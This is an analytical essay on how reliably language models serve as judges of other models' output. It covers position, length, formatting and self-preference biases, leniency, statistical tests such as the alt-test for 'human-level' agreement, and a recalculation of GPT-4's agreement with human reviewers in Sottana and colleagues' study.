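On graded tasks, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed with people better on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a problem for a tool that mostly grades machine output. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect a bias towards model-written text, but the two kinds of text came from different datasets with different questions, which could also explain the gap.

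They ask for a fresh check on each task because they found nothing that reliably predicts how a judge will do on a new one. How much people agree with each other doesn't fully explain which tasks the models did poorly on. The best model overall isn't the best on every task. On SummEval, GPT-4o scored 0.35, while the open model Mixtral-8x22B scored 0.54. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and rewording the prompt didn't systematically improve results.

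Judges' performance still depends on the task in 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three test sets. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH). But Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three sets.

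### Errors that don't average out

If a judge's mistakes were random, grading more answers would solve most of the problem, because errors in one direction would cancel errors in the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows why this fails when a judge passes or fails answers. In its example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the expected pass rate is

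p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

A system that is right 50% of the time will appear to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time. The judge therefore shrinks the gap between the two systems from 40 points to 24. Its figure is correct only for a system that is right 75% of the time. Grading more answers would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this error.

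Researchers can estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled, then reverse the formula to get θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6. But this works only if the error rates are the same for every system. If the judge scores long answers or its own answers more leniently, each system needs its own correction and the ranking may be wrong.

Repeating the same judgment doesn't help either. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (0.992 out of 1) but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

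### The order of the answers

Most of GPT-4's reversals in the swapping test by Zheng and colleagues favoured the first answer. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, chose whichever answer came first in 30%, and chose whichever came second in 5%. Claude v1 was much worse, choosing whichever answer came first 75% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart.

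Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-bench by showing judges every pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The best recent judges are therefore nearly free of this bias on ordinary chat answers, but a newer model can have more of it than an older one from the same company. The researchers had switched off the newer models' built-in reasoning, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

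The bias is larger on harder material. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on formal mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. The bias also varies by task within a single model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it strongly preferred the second answer on SummEval. Among 908 pairs where the order affected Haiku's verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs and whichever came first in both orders for one.

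The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of judge calls and leaves those pairs without a winner. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this on 400 MT-bench comparisons and found that agreement with people rose by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised that gain to 7.5 points, and the same combination raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, but the test used pairs of identical answers, which even the 2023 judges called ties.

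Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that critics make too much of these reversals. They had judges compare 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. When the two texts were swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. A reversal between nearly equal texts does little harm to a ranking because either verdict is almost equally plausible, but a wrong verdict on very different texts does more damage, and such errors tend to push a text's score in one direction. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. The correlation for the closest pairs was 0.25, which could easily be chance.

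This is a good defence of judges that rank texts or systems of widely varying quality. It is weaker when the systems are all good, and Brocai and Becker say that close pairs will matter more as models improve. Their data also shows that the direction of the bias is hard to predict. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed itself, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% on student essays.

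### Length and formatting

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original one. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 chose the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 chose it in 2 of the 23 cases (9%).

Soumik ran a similar test with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. He scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges preferred it 88% to 100% of the time, so Claude wasn't always choosing the shorter answer.

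Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011. That is hard to reconcile with *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which found that length was strongly correlated with win rate on MT-bench, both for GPT-4 and for the human raters. A judge that agrees with those raters more than 80% of the time should show some of the same correlation, so the near-zero figures may result from how Norman and colleagues calculated them. Soumik's results are more believable, and they suggest that the preference has disappeared in only some judges. Adjusting for length afterwards also works, at least for rankings, since it improved the match between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

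Formatting may now matter more than length. Soumik had the judges compare the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale, four of the five judges favoured markdown by between 0.40 and 0.76. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, favoured it by 0.10.

### A model's own answers

On MT-bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence of self-preference inconclusive because the data was limited and the judges also favoured some other models.

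Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above those of professional writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' versions. But the human judges barely agreed with each other on these comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard.

This bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) both conclude that a test needs an independent measure of quality, such as human scores. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to misjudge answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer because of inability rather than bias. The paper therefore tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers more than it prefers wrong answers from an equally capable model.

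Judges' bias toward their own answers varies in size across recent tests. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Knowing which model wrote each answer did not explain the bias, so the usual remedy of hiding the names is unlikely to remove it. The effect looked smaller in *AgentLens* (2026), which had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same coding contests between the two models. Changing the judge moved the scores by about 4% of the range, and both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work on average.

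The medical study compared model judges only with each other. It shows that models rate their own answers higher than other models do, but it doesn't show whose ratings are closer to a doctor's. There isn't good evidence that self-preference has shrunk since 2023, so it is still safest not to use a model to judge a contest in which it is competing.

### Leniency

A lenient judge can have a high agreement rate. If 95% of the answers in a test set are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no errors. Google warned about this in October 2026 in guidance on checking judges, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

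Many recent judges lean towards passing. *OSReward* (2026) had judges decide whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest judges. But some lean the other way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judging set-ups, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On its near-agreement items, Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were all wrong passes, while GPT-5.5's were all wrong failures. Two judges with similar accuracy could therefore have quite different pass rates.

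The prompt also affects leniency. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 gave an average of 2.59 for fluency when it had to write a reason first, and 3.66 when it picked from a list of descriptions. The experts' average was 4.61. In the 2026 comparison of set-ups, the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, close to an even balance between the two kinds of error.

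*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges were good at recognising correct answers but poor at catching wrong ones. An ordinary majority vote among several judges didn't fix this, because they shared the same weakness. Estimating the bias from a set of human-labelled answers and correcting for it worked better.

### Whether people are any less biased

Defenders of judges reply that people have biases too. The human raters on MT-bench also tended to prefer longer answers, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and judges. A judge whose only biases are ones people share is no worse a substitute for them. But shared biases also inflate measured agreement, which Bavaresco and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method.

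To show that a judge is more biased than people, researchers need to give both the same items, designed so that any preference reveals a bias. Soumik did this with 30 of his formatting pairs. Two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs and two people, the smallest of these gaps could be chance, but the largest is too big to be chance. So at least one judge was clearly more biased than the people, while GPT-4o was about as biased as they were.

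It also matters whether errors cancel when several raters vote. Some of people's errors do, because people differ in their habits. Combining votes from different models removes fewer errors than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among judges was unreliable because their errors were correlated. People's errors are correlated too, since most raters seem to like long answers. A direct test would have a panel of people and a panel of models judge the same items with known answers, and compare the errors that remain after each panel votes.

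## The case that "human level" must be defined first

The optimists and the sceptics disagree partly because they compared judges with different people in different ways. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 mostly with single graduate students, while Bavaresco and colleagues compared models with the pooled responses of crowd workers or experts. On the third view, neither result answers the general question, because "human level" has no fixed meaning until a researcher says which people set the standard, how the comparison works and what the verdicts will be used for.

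### How a judge can look better than it is

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each mark ten answers as pass or fail, and a judge marks the same ten:

| Answers | Ana | Ben | Carla | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2, 3, 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 5, 6 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 7, 8 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 9, 10 | pass | pass | fail | pass |

Any two of the people agree on six of the ten answers, and the judge agrees with the majority on seven. A researcher could compare 70% with 60% and report that the judge had overtaken people, but this compares agreement with a majority to agreement between two individuals. The judge agrees with each single person on only five answers, fewer than the six on which two people agree. Each person matches the majority on eight answers, more than the judge's seven, although the person's own vote counts towards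 that majority.

It also matters which answers the judge gets wrong. Here it fails three answers that every person passed. If it had instead failed answers 5, 7 and 9, where the people were split, it would still match the majority on seven answers, but it would also agree with each person on seven. We could fairly call that judge as good as a person.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a definition that avoids the mismatch. Under it, a judge can replace a person if it represents the rest of the group about as well as that person does. Their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three people to have labelled the same items.

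The test starts by leaving out one person, say Ana. For each answer, the researcher calculates what share of the other people agreed with the judge and what share agreed with Ana. Whichever has the higher share gets a point, and both get one if they tie. For numerical scores, the test uses the distance from the others' scores instead of shares. Averaging the points over all the answers gives ρ(judge) and ρ(Ana).

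A judge is cheaper than a person, so the test lets it do slightly worse. The allowance is ε, and the judge "beats" Ana if the data reject the hypothesis that

ρ(judge) ≤ ρ(Ana) − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The statistical test is a paired t-test. If d̄ is ρ(Ana) − ρ(judge), s is the standard deviation of the differences on single answers and n is the number of answers, then

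t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and a sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the judge. The researcher repeats this for each person and tightens the threshold to allow for running several tests. The share of people the judge beats is its winning rate, and the judge passes if that is at least 0.5.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla are experts who have now marked 100 answers, with these invented results:

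| Person left out | Judge closer to the others | Person closer | Tie | d̄ | p if ε = 0.2 | p if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 20 | 65 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 18 | 20 | 62 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Carla | 5 | 20 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

In Ana's row, ρ(judge) is 0.80 and ρ(Ana) is 0.85. The standard deviation is 0.592, so with ε at 0.2, t = (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.592 / 10) ≈ −2.5. The p-value of 0.006 is the chance of a result at least this good if the judge really fell short of Ana by the full 0.2. Ana's and Ben's p-values are both low enough to count as wins for the judge even after the correction, so it beats two of the three people and passes. With ε at 0.1, it beats none of them and fails.

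In every comparison, the person was closer to the rest of the group at least as often as the judge was. The judge passed because its shortfall was small compared with the allowance. Passing the alt-test therefore means the judge is close enough to justify the saving, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person.

### Results of the test

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The last two can't process images, so they sat out two of the datasets. With a plain prompt, the results were:

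| Task | People | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about food, service and so on | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Yes/no questions about climate articles | Trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Students | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Relations between pairs of words | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
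| Quality of prompts | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram shapes | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| MT-bench comparisons | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. Adding four worked examples to the prompt allowed GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pass on SummEval. That left MT-bench as the only dataset where no model Calderon and colleagues tested passed with any prompt.

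GPT-4o failed the test on the data behind the original claim of human-level agreement. It matched the majority vote on 68% of the MT-bench comparisons, and two people agreed with each other on 66%, but it didn't beat any of the three raters. This doesn't overturn the 2023 result. Only 120 comparisons had enough raters for the test, with about two people on each, so the "rest of the group" was usually one person. With so little data, a judge can fail even if it is good enough.

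Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin images, every model passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

The SummEval results show a weakness in the test. The experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 on 89% of the summaries. Mistral also gave mostly 5s and passed the test for that quality, although its scores across all four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would also pass, because it would tie with the left-out person nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores when the labels are this lopsided.

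### A version for raters who come and go

The alt-test needs the same people to label all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of its 20 datasets don't meet this condition. Its replacement test, which shares several authors with the alt-test, ignores who gave which label. It draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then swaps one of the three for the judge's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones, and repeats the process many times.

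The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, replacing a person's label with the judge's raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement must stay below 0.44 and its alpha above 0.56. The allowance is smaller on tasks where people agree closely, whereas the original test sets it by the type of rater.

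Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset. Picking the best of several prompts for each combination raised the number of passes to 95 (47%), but choosing a prompt after seeing the results gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck.

Formal tests can still differ in what they measure. Omar and colleagues contrast theirs with the Statistical Turing Test, an earlier procedure that checks whether a panel that includes a model is equivalent to an all-human one. A judge that made the panel more consistent would fail the Statistical Turing Test because it differs from people, but it would pass the other two tests, which only require that it not be much worse than people.

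### Items on which people are unsure

A single agreement figure mixes clear cases with cases that people disagree on. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. In one of its datasets, MNLI, five people labeled each pair of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its verdict was its most common answer over 20 runs.

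| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | People with each other (alpha) | Judge with the majority (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, Claude seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. But it does worse than people on items where they all agree, and better only on items where they disagree, where doing better is easy. If two people disagree about whether an answer passes, their agreement on it is zero, while a coin toss is certain to match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a judge that labels at random and found that it could also appear to agree with people better than they agreed with each other if enough of the items were contested.

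The second row of the table exaggerates the gap between the judge and people, though, because it includes only the pairs on which all five people agree. That guarantees those people a perfect score, when a sixth person might well have dissented on some of the pairs. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between the judge and one of the five people left out at random. The other four are unanimous on about 63% of the pairs, which is the 58% on which all five agree plus a fifth of the 25% that have one dissenter. The left-out person agrees with the four on 58/63 of these, or about 92%, and the judge agrees with them on about 88%. So Claude fell short of people on the clear cases by roughly four points, rather than the 11 points between its 89% agreement with all five and a perfect score. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives about 80% for the judge and 91% for a person,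 a much larger gap.

There is less evidence about GPT-4. Elangovan and colleagues looked at MT-bench comparisons between three pairs of models, using only those with at least three human votes. The raters were unanimous on 51 of these comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 40 and disagreed on 11.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. For matters of taste, where no single score is right, they propose comparing distributions of scores instead. They group items by the people's median score and measure how far the judge's distribution in each group is from the people's. Charts of these distributions can reveal faults that a single number doesn't show. When Mistral Large scored the coherence of SummEval summaries, its alpha with the experts was 0.49, which gives little indication of what went wrong.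 The chart shows that the model almost never gave a 5, while the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. The method can miss errors on single items, because a score that is wrong for one summary may still fit the overall distribution.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Even a full spread of votes can mislead if each rater had to pick one answer. A rater deciding whether a comment is toxic may think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, because the comment lacks context or because "toxic" hasn't been defined precisely. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because it can occur with only one rater.

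Forced choices hide whether raters disagree with each other or each consider more than one answer reasonable. Suppose ten people split five to five on whether a comment is toxic. That split could occur because five are sure it is toxic and five are sure it isn't, or because all ten think either answer is reasonable and picked one more or less at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that under their model, nobody can recover the underlying views from forced choices unless the instructions cover every such case, for example by offering a "maybe" for when both answers are reasonable. They propose asking raters for a response set instead, meaning every answer they consider reasonable.

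Forcing raters to pick one label can change which judge looks best. Suppose people who can't decide tend to answer "not toxic", while a judge that finds the same comments borderline tends to answer "toxic". The judge's answers will often differ from theirs, even though it shares their view of every comment. A second judge that misreads the borderline comments as plainly harmless will match people's answers and look better. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would be better off with the first judge.

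Guerdan and colleagues found, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, that validating against forced choices could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first when the models were judged against response sets.

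That example depends on an assumption about the people who rated the comments. They had given only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model their response sets by assuming some probability that a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In one version of the analysis, with five judges, Claude was the best choice if that probability was 20% or lower, and Mistral Small was the best if it was 30% or higher. The analysis shows convincingly that the choice of judge can depend on something forced votes don't record, but it doesn't show that Mistral Small was the better judge of toxicity. Settling that would require asking at least some of the raters for their response sets.

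Guerdan and colleagues also criticise the measure that Elangovan and colleagues propose for matters of taste. It compares spreads of votes, which is better than reducing them to a majority, but the votes are still forced choices, so the measure has the same limitation.

### Objections to defining it this way

Critics can say that the alt-test only moves the argument from the agreement figure to the allowance, ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, nearly all of them failed on every dataset when it was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. In their simulations, a judge exactly as error-prone as the people passed with fewer than 50 items at an ε of 0.2, but did not pass when ε was below 0.1. The recommended ε is also highest when the judge replaces experts, because experts are expensive, yet those may be the tasks where a wrong verdict does the most harm.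 Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing one. The newer test has the same problem, since someone still had to decide that a 10% increase in disagreement is acceptable. Even so, stating an allowance is better than the usual practice of printing two agreement figures side by side without saying how large a gap would matter.

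In practice, few studies collect enough votes. MT-bench and some of the newer checks averaged two or fewer per item, and Elangovan and colleagues note that some recent datasets have only one. Omar and colleagues removed the need for the same people to label every item, but their test still needs three labels on each. A new study can meet this requirement, since three people labelling 100 items is usually enough. But most published claims of human-level agreement can't be tested afterwards because they lack those labels.

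The most fundamental objection is that people can be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their definition, the best possible judge of labels always gives the majority verdict. If two of three raters miss an error in a proof and the judge catches it, the judge scores lower for catching it. Where correct answers exist, they recommend comparing both the judge and the people with those answers and setting ε to zero. They give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but beats only one of the three people.

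A researcher with only one trusted expert can test whether the judge or a group of non-experts agrees more closely with that expert. The choice of non-experts is then critical, because almost any judge will look good beside careless ones. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent such misuse, and they ask researchers to describe their raters and publish the human labels.

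The alt-test also checks verdicts on single items, but some users only need to rank systems. A judge could fail the test and still rank systems correctly. It could also pass and get the ranking wrong, if its small shortfall in agreement came entirely from underrating one system.

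## Summarising, simplifying and correcting text: the study by Sottana and colleagues

If a judge only has to rank systems, researchers can test it by comparing its ranking with people's. Sottana, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4*, did this for GPT-4 on summarising news articles, simplifying text and correcting grammatical errors. They concluded that GPT-4 correlated strongly with human judgment on summarisation and simplification, and moderately on correction. Their appendix gives each reviewer's average score for each system, and some other ways of calculating agreement from these scores lead to a different conclusion.

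### The design

For each task, the team drew 100 random texts from a standard dataset. Every text had four outputs to score: one from an open model, two from OpenAI models, and the gold reference, which is the human-written answer supplied with the dataset.

| Task | Outputs besides the reference | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | T0pp, GPT-3, ChatGPT | Relevance, fluency, coherence, consistency |
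| Simplification | Flan-T5, InstructGPT, ChatGPT | Meaning, fluency, simplicity |
| Correction | OPT-IML, GPT-3, ChatGPT | Meaning, grammaticality, over-correction |

Reviewers scored most criteria from 1 to 5. For grammaticality they counted the errors left in the sentence, and for over-correction they graded the extent of needless changes. Which changes are needless depends on the purpose of the correction. Language learners need the smallest edit that makes a sentence grammatical, while someone revising a text wants it to sound natural, however many words change. Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023) described both kinds of correction in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* and found that GPT models tend to edit for naturalness. Sottana and colleagues told their reviewers to prefer minimal edits.

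The three human reviewers came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. All lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had a degree in English language or literature. Each scored every output, which took 16 hours. GPT-4 served as a fourth reviewer and scored the same outputs, with the criteria and scales in its prompt.

Sottana and colleagues averaged each reviewer's scores for each system over the 100 texts and turned the averages into ranks from 1 to 4, so that a strict reviewer and a generous one could still agree. They then computed Krippendorff's alpha on these ranks rather than on the scores for individual outputs. The mean alpha over the ten criteria was 0.88 for the three people and 0.70 with GPT-4 added.

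### Alpha on four ranks

Each of these alphas rests on four ranks per reviewer, however many texts went into the averages. With so few numbers, alpha for two reviewers reduces to a simple formula. If neither reviewer has ties, their pooled ranks are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. These eight numbers form 28 pairs, whose squared differences add to 80, so the expected disagreement is 80/28. The observed disagreement is Σd²/4, where d is the difference between the two ranks a system received. Therefore

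α = 1 − (Σd²/4) / (80/28) = 1 − 0.0875 Σd²

| How the second ranking differs from the first | Σd² | α |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two neighbours swap places | 2 | 0.825 |
| First and second swap, and so do third and fourth | 4 | 0.65 |
| One system moves two places | 6 | 0.475 |
| The first system moves to last | 12 | −0.05 |
| The order reverses | 20 | −0.75 |

Without ties, alpha can take only 11 values, with none between 0.825 and 1. Each of the many 0.83s in the paper's appendix means that two reviewers' rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent systems. Four of the 24 possible orders give an alpha of at least 0.825, so a judge that ordered the systems at random would do that well one time in six. Agreement on ten criteria is better evidence than agreement on one, but the criteria overlap, because a system that writes coherent summaries will often write relevant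 ones too.

The same caution applies to the human figure of 0.88. It shows that three people's average scores over 100 texts put four systems in nearly the same order. They may have disagreed often about individual outputs, and the published figures can't show how often.

### GPT-4 against each person

The drop in alpha from 0.88 to 0.70 understates how much GPT-4 disagreed with the people. Adding GPT-4 to the three human reviewers makes six pairs, but three of those pairs are still purely human, so strong agreement among the people raises the pooled alpha. For example, if three people rank the systems identically and a fourth reviewer reverses their order, that reviewer's alpha with each person is −0.75, but the pooled alpha is 0.06. GPT-4's disagreement was less extreme on the fluency of simplified text. The three people gave identical rankings and GPT-4's alpha with each of them was 0.03,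 but the pooled alpha was 0.50.

The appendix also lists alpha for every pair of reviewers, which makes it possible to average the human pairs and the GPT-4 pairs separately. The first two columns below are a recalculation from those figures, not a result that Sottana and colleagues reported:

| Task | Two people | GPT-4 and one person | All four reviewers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
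| Simplification | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Correction | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| All ten criteria | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

On this reading, GPT-4 did fairly well on summarisation, but no better on simplification than on correction. Even in the pooled figures, simplification is much closer to correction than to summarisation, so it is hard to see why the paper groups it with summarisation.

The recalculation doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard for GPT-4, though. Each average covers only three criteria, and one very poor result lowers it (fluency in simplification, meaning in correction). Without those two criteria, the averages would be 0.57 for simplification and 0.63 for correction. On two criteria, GPT-4 also agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On simplicity, both average alphas were 0.65, because GPT-4 ranked the systems exactly as the third reviewer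 did and the first two reviewers' rankings matched each other. On over-correction, GPT-4 averaged 0.57 with people, compared with 0.64 among people.

### What the ranks hide

The average scores behind the ranks show a different weakness. For the fluency of summaries, they were:

| Output | The three people | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.87 to 3.40 | 4.98 |
| T0pp | 3.44 to 4.66 | 4.93 |
| GPT-3 | 4.62 to 4.92 | 5.00 |
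| ChatGPT | 4.82 to 4.96 | 5.00 |

One reviewer scored the references about three points below GPT-3's summaries, while GPT-4 scored them 0.02 below. GPT-4's average scores imply that it took off only nine points across 400 summaries, two from the references and seven from T0pp. Those nine points were still enough to produce a ranking that had an alpha of 0.77 with each person's. Computed from the average scores instead of the ranks, alpha is about −0.12 between GPT-4 and a person, compared with 0.76 between two people. Some of the drop from 0.77 is due to GPT-4's leniency, which the ranks were meant to remove. The rest is more serious, because GPT-4 hardly distinguished between summaries that people thought very different.

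The same thing happened with the fluency of simplified text, except that ranking made GPT-4 look worse instead of better. GPT-4's averages ran from 4.95 for InstructGPT to 5.00 for ChatGPT and the reference. The averages and standard deviations imply that it gave a 5 to 397 of the 400 outputs. It gave a 4 to one Flan-T5 output, and a 4 and a 1 to two InstructGPT outputs. Those three scores determined the ranking and the alpha of 0.03, since the four systems would have tied if all three had been 5s.

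GPT-4 had almost no preference on fluency, so its scores don't show that it preferred a different order from the people. The people preferred ChatGPT's text, which they scored between 4.47 and 4.93, to the references, which they scored between 2.10 and 3.70. Part of the gap may come from formatting. The dataset text printed in the paper has spaces before commas and full stops, which could annoy a human reader more than it affects a model.

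Meaning in correction is the criterion on which GPT-4 did worst, with alphas of −0.05, −0.05 and −0.23. These numbers mix near-ties with one real disagreement:

| Output | The three people | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.74 to 4.91 | 4.86 |
| OPT-IML | 4.94 to 5.00 | 4.37 |
| GPT-3 | 4.75 to 4.95 | 4.88 |
| ChatGPT | 4.68 to 4.89 | 4.79 |

Every reviewer, human or model, scored the reference, GPT-3 and ChatGPT within 0.11 points of each other, and GPT-4 put those three in the same order as two of the people. The disagreement is over OPT-IML, which all three people ranked first and GPT-4 ranked last, by 0.42 points. Moving one system from first to last moves each of the others up a place, and that alone gives an alpha of −0.05.

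OPT-IML's low score is likely due to GPT-4 taking marks off for uncorrected errors. According to the human judges, OPT-IML left the most errors in place and made the fewest needless changes. A sentence that is barely changed keeps its meaning, so high marks for meaning make sense even if the correction is poor. Flan-T5 fits the same pattern in simplification. It often returned its input unchanged, and people gave it 4.83 to 4.97 for meaning, while GPT-4 gave it 4.55 and ranked ChatGPT above it. In both cases, GPT-4 seems to have lowered the score for meaning because the system did the task badly. Shen and colleagues saw a similar fault in GPT-4's scores for news summaries.

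Ranks can also make a large disagreement look small. On all four summarisation criteria, the people put the reference last and GPT-4 put T0pp last. This counts as one swap of neighbouring ranks, which lowers alpha only a little. But GPT-4 rated the references 0.78 points more coherent than T0pp's summaries, while the people rated them 0.69 to 1.03 points less coherent. Alpha for coherence is still 0.83 between GPT-4 and every person.

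The human reviewers' rankings also depend on small differences. The first reviewer's average scores for over-correction were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 for three of the four outputs, on a scale where 0 means none. Some of the disagreement among people on that criterion is therefore probably noise too, which makes the human baseline look lower than it should.

### The study's limits and its later use

Sottana and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and list several limitations. Three reviewers and 100 texts per task may be too few for the findings to generalise. They tried two to five prompts per task, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. They chose the models and settings using automatic metrics, which they then found to be poor guides to human judgment. The training data for some of the models probably included the datasets.

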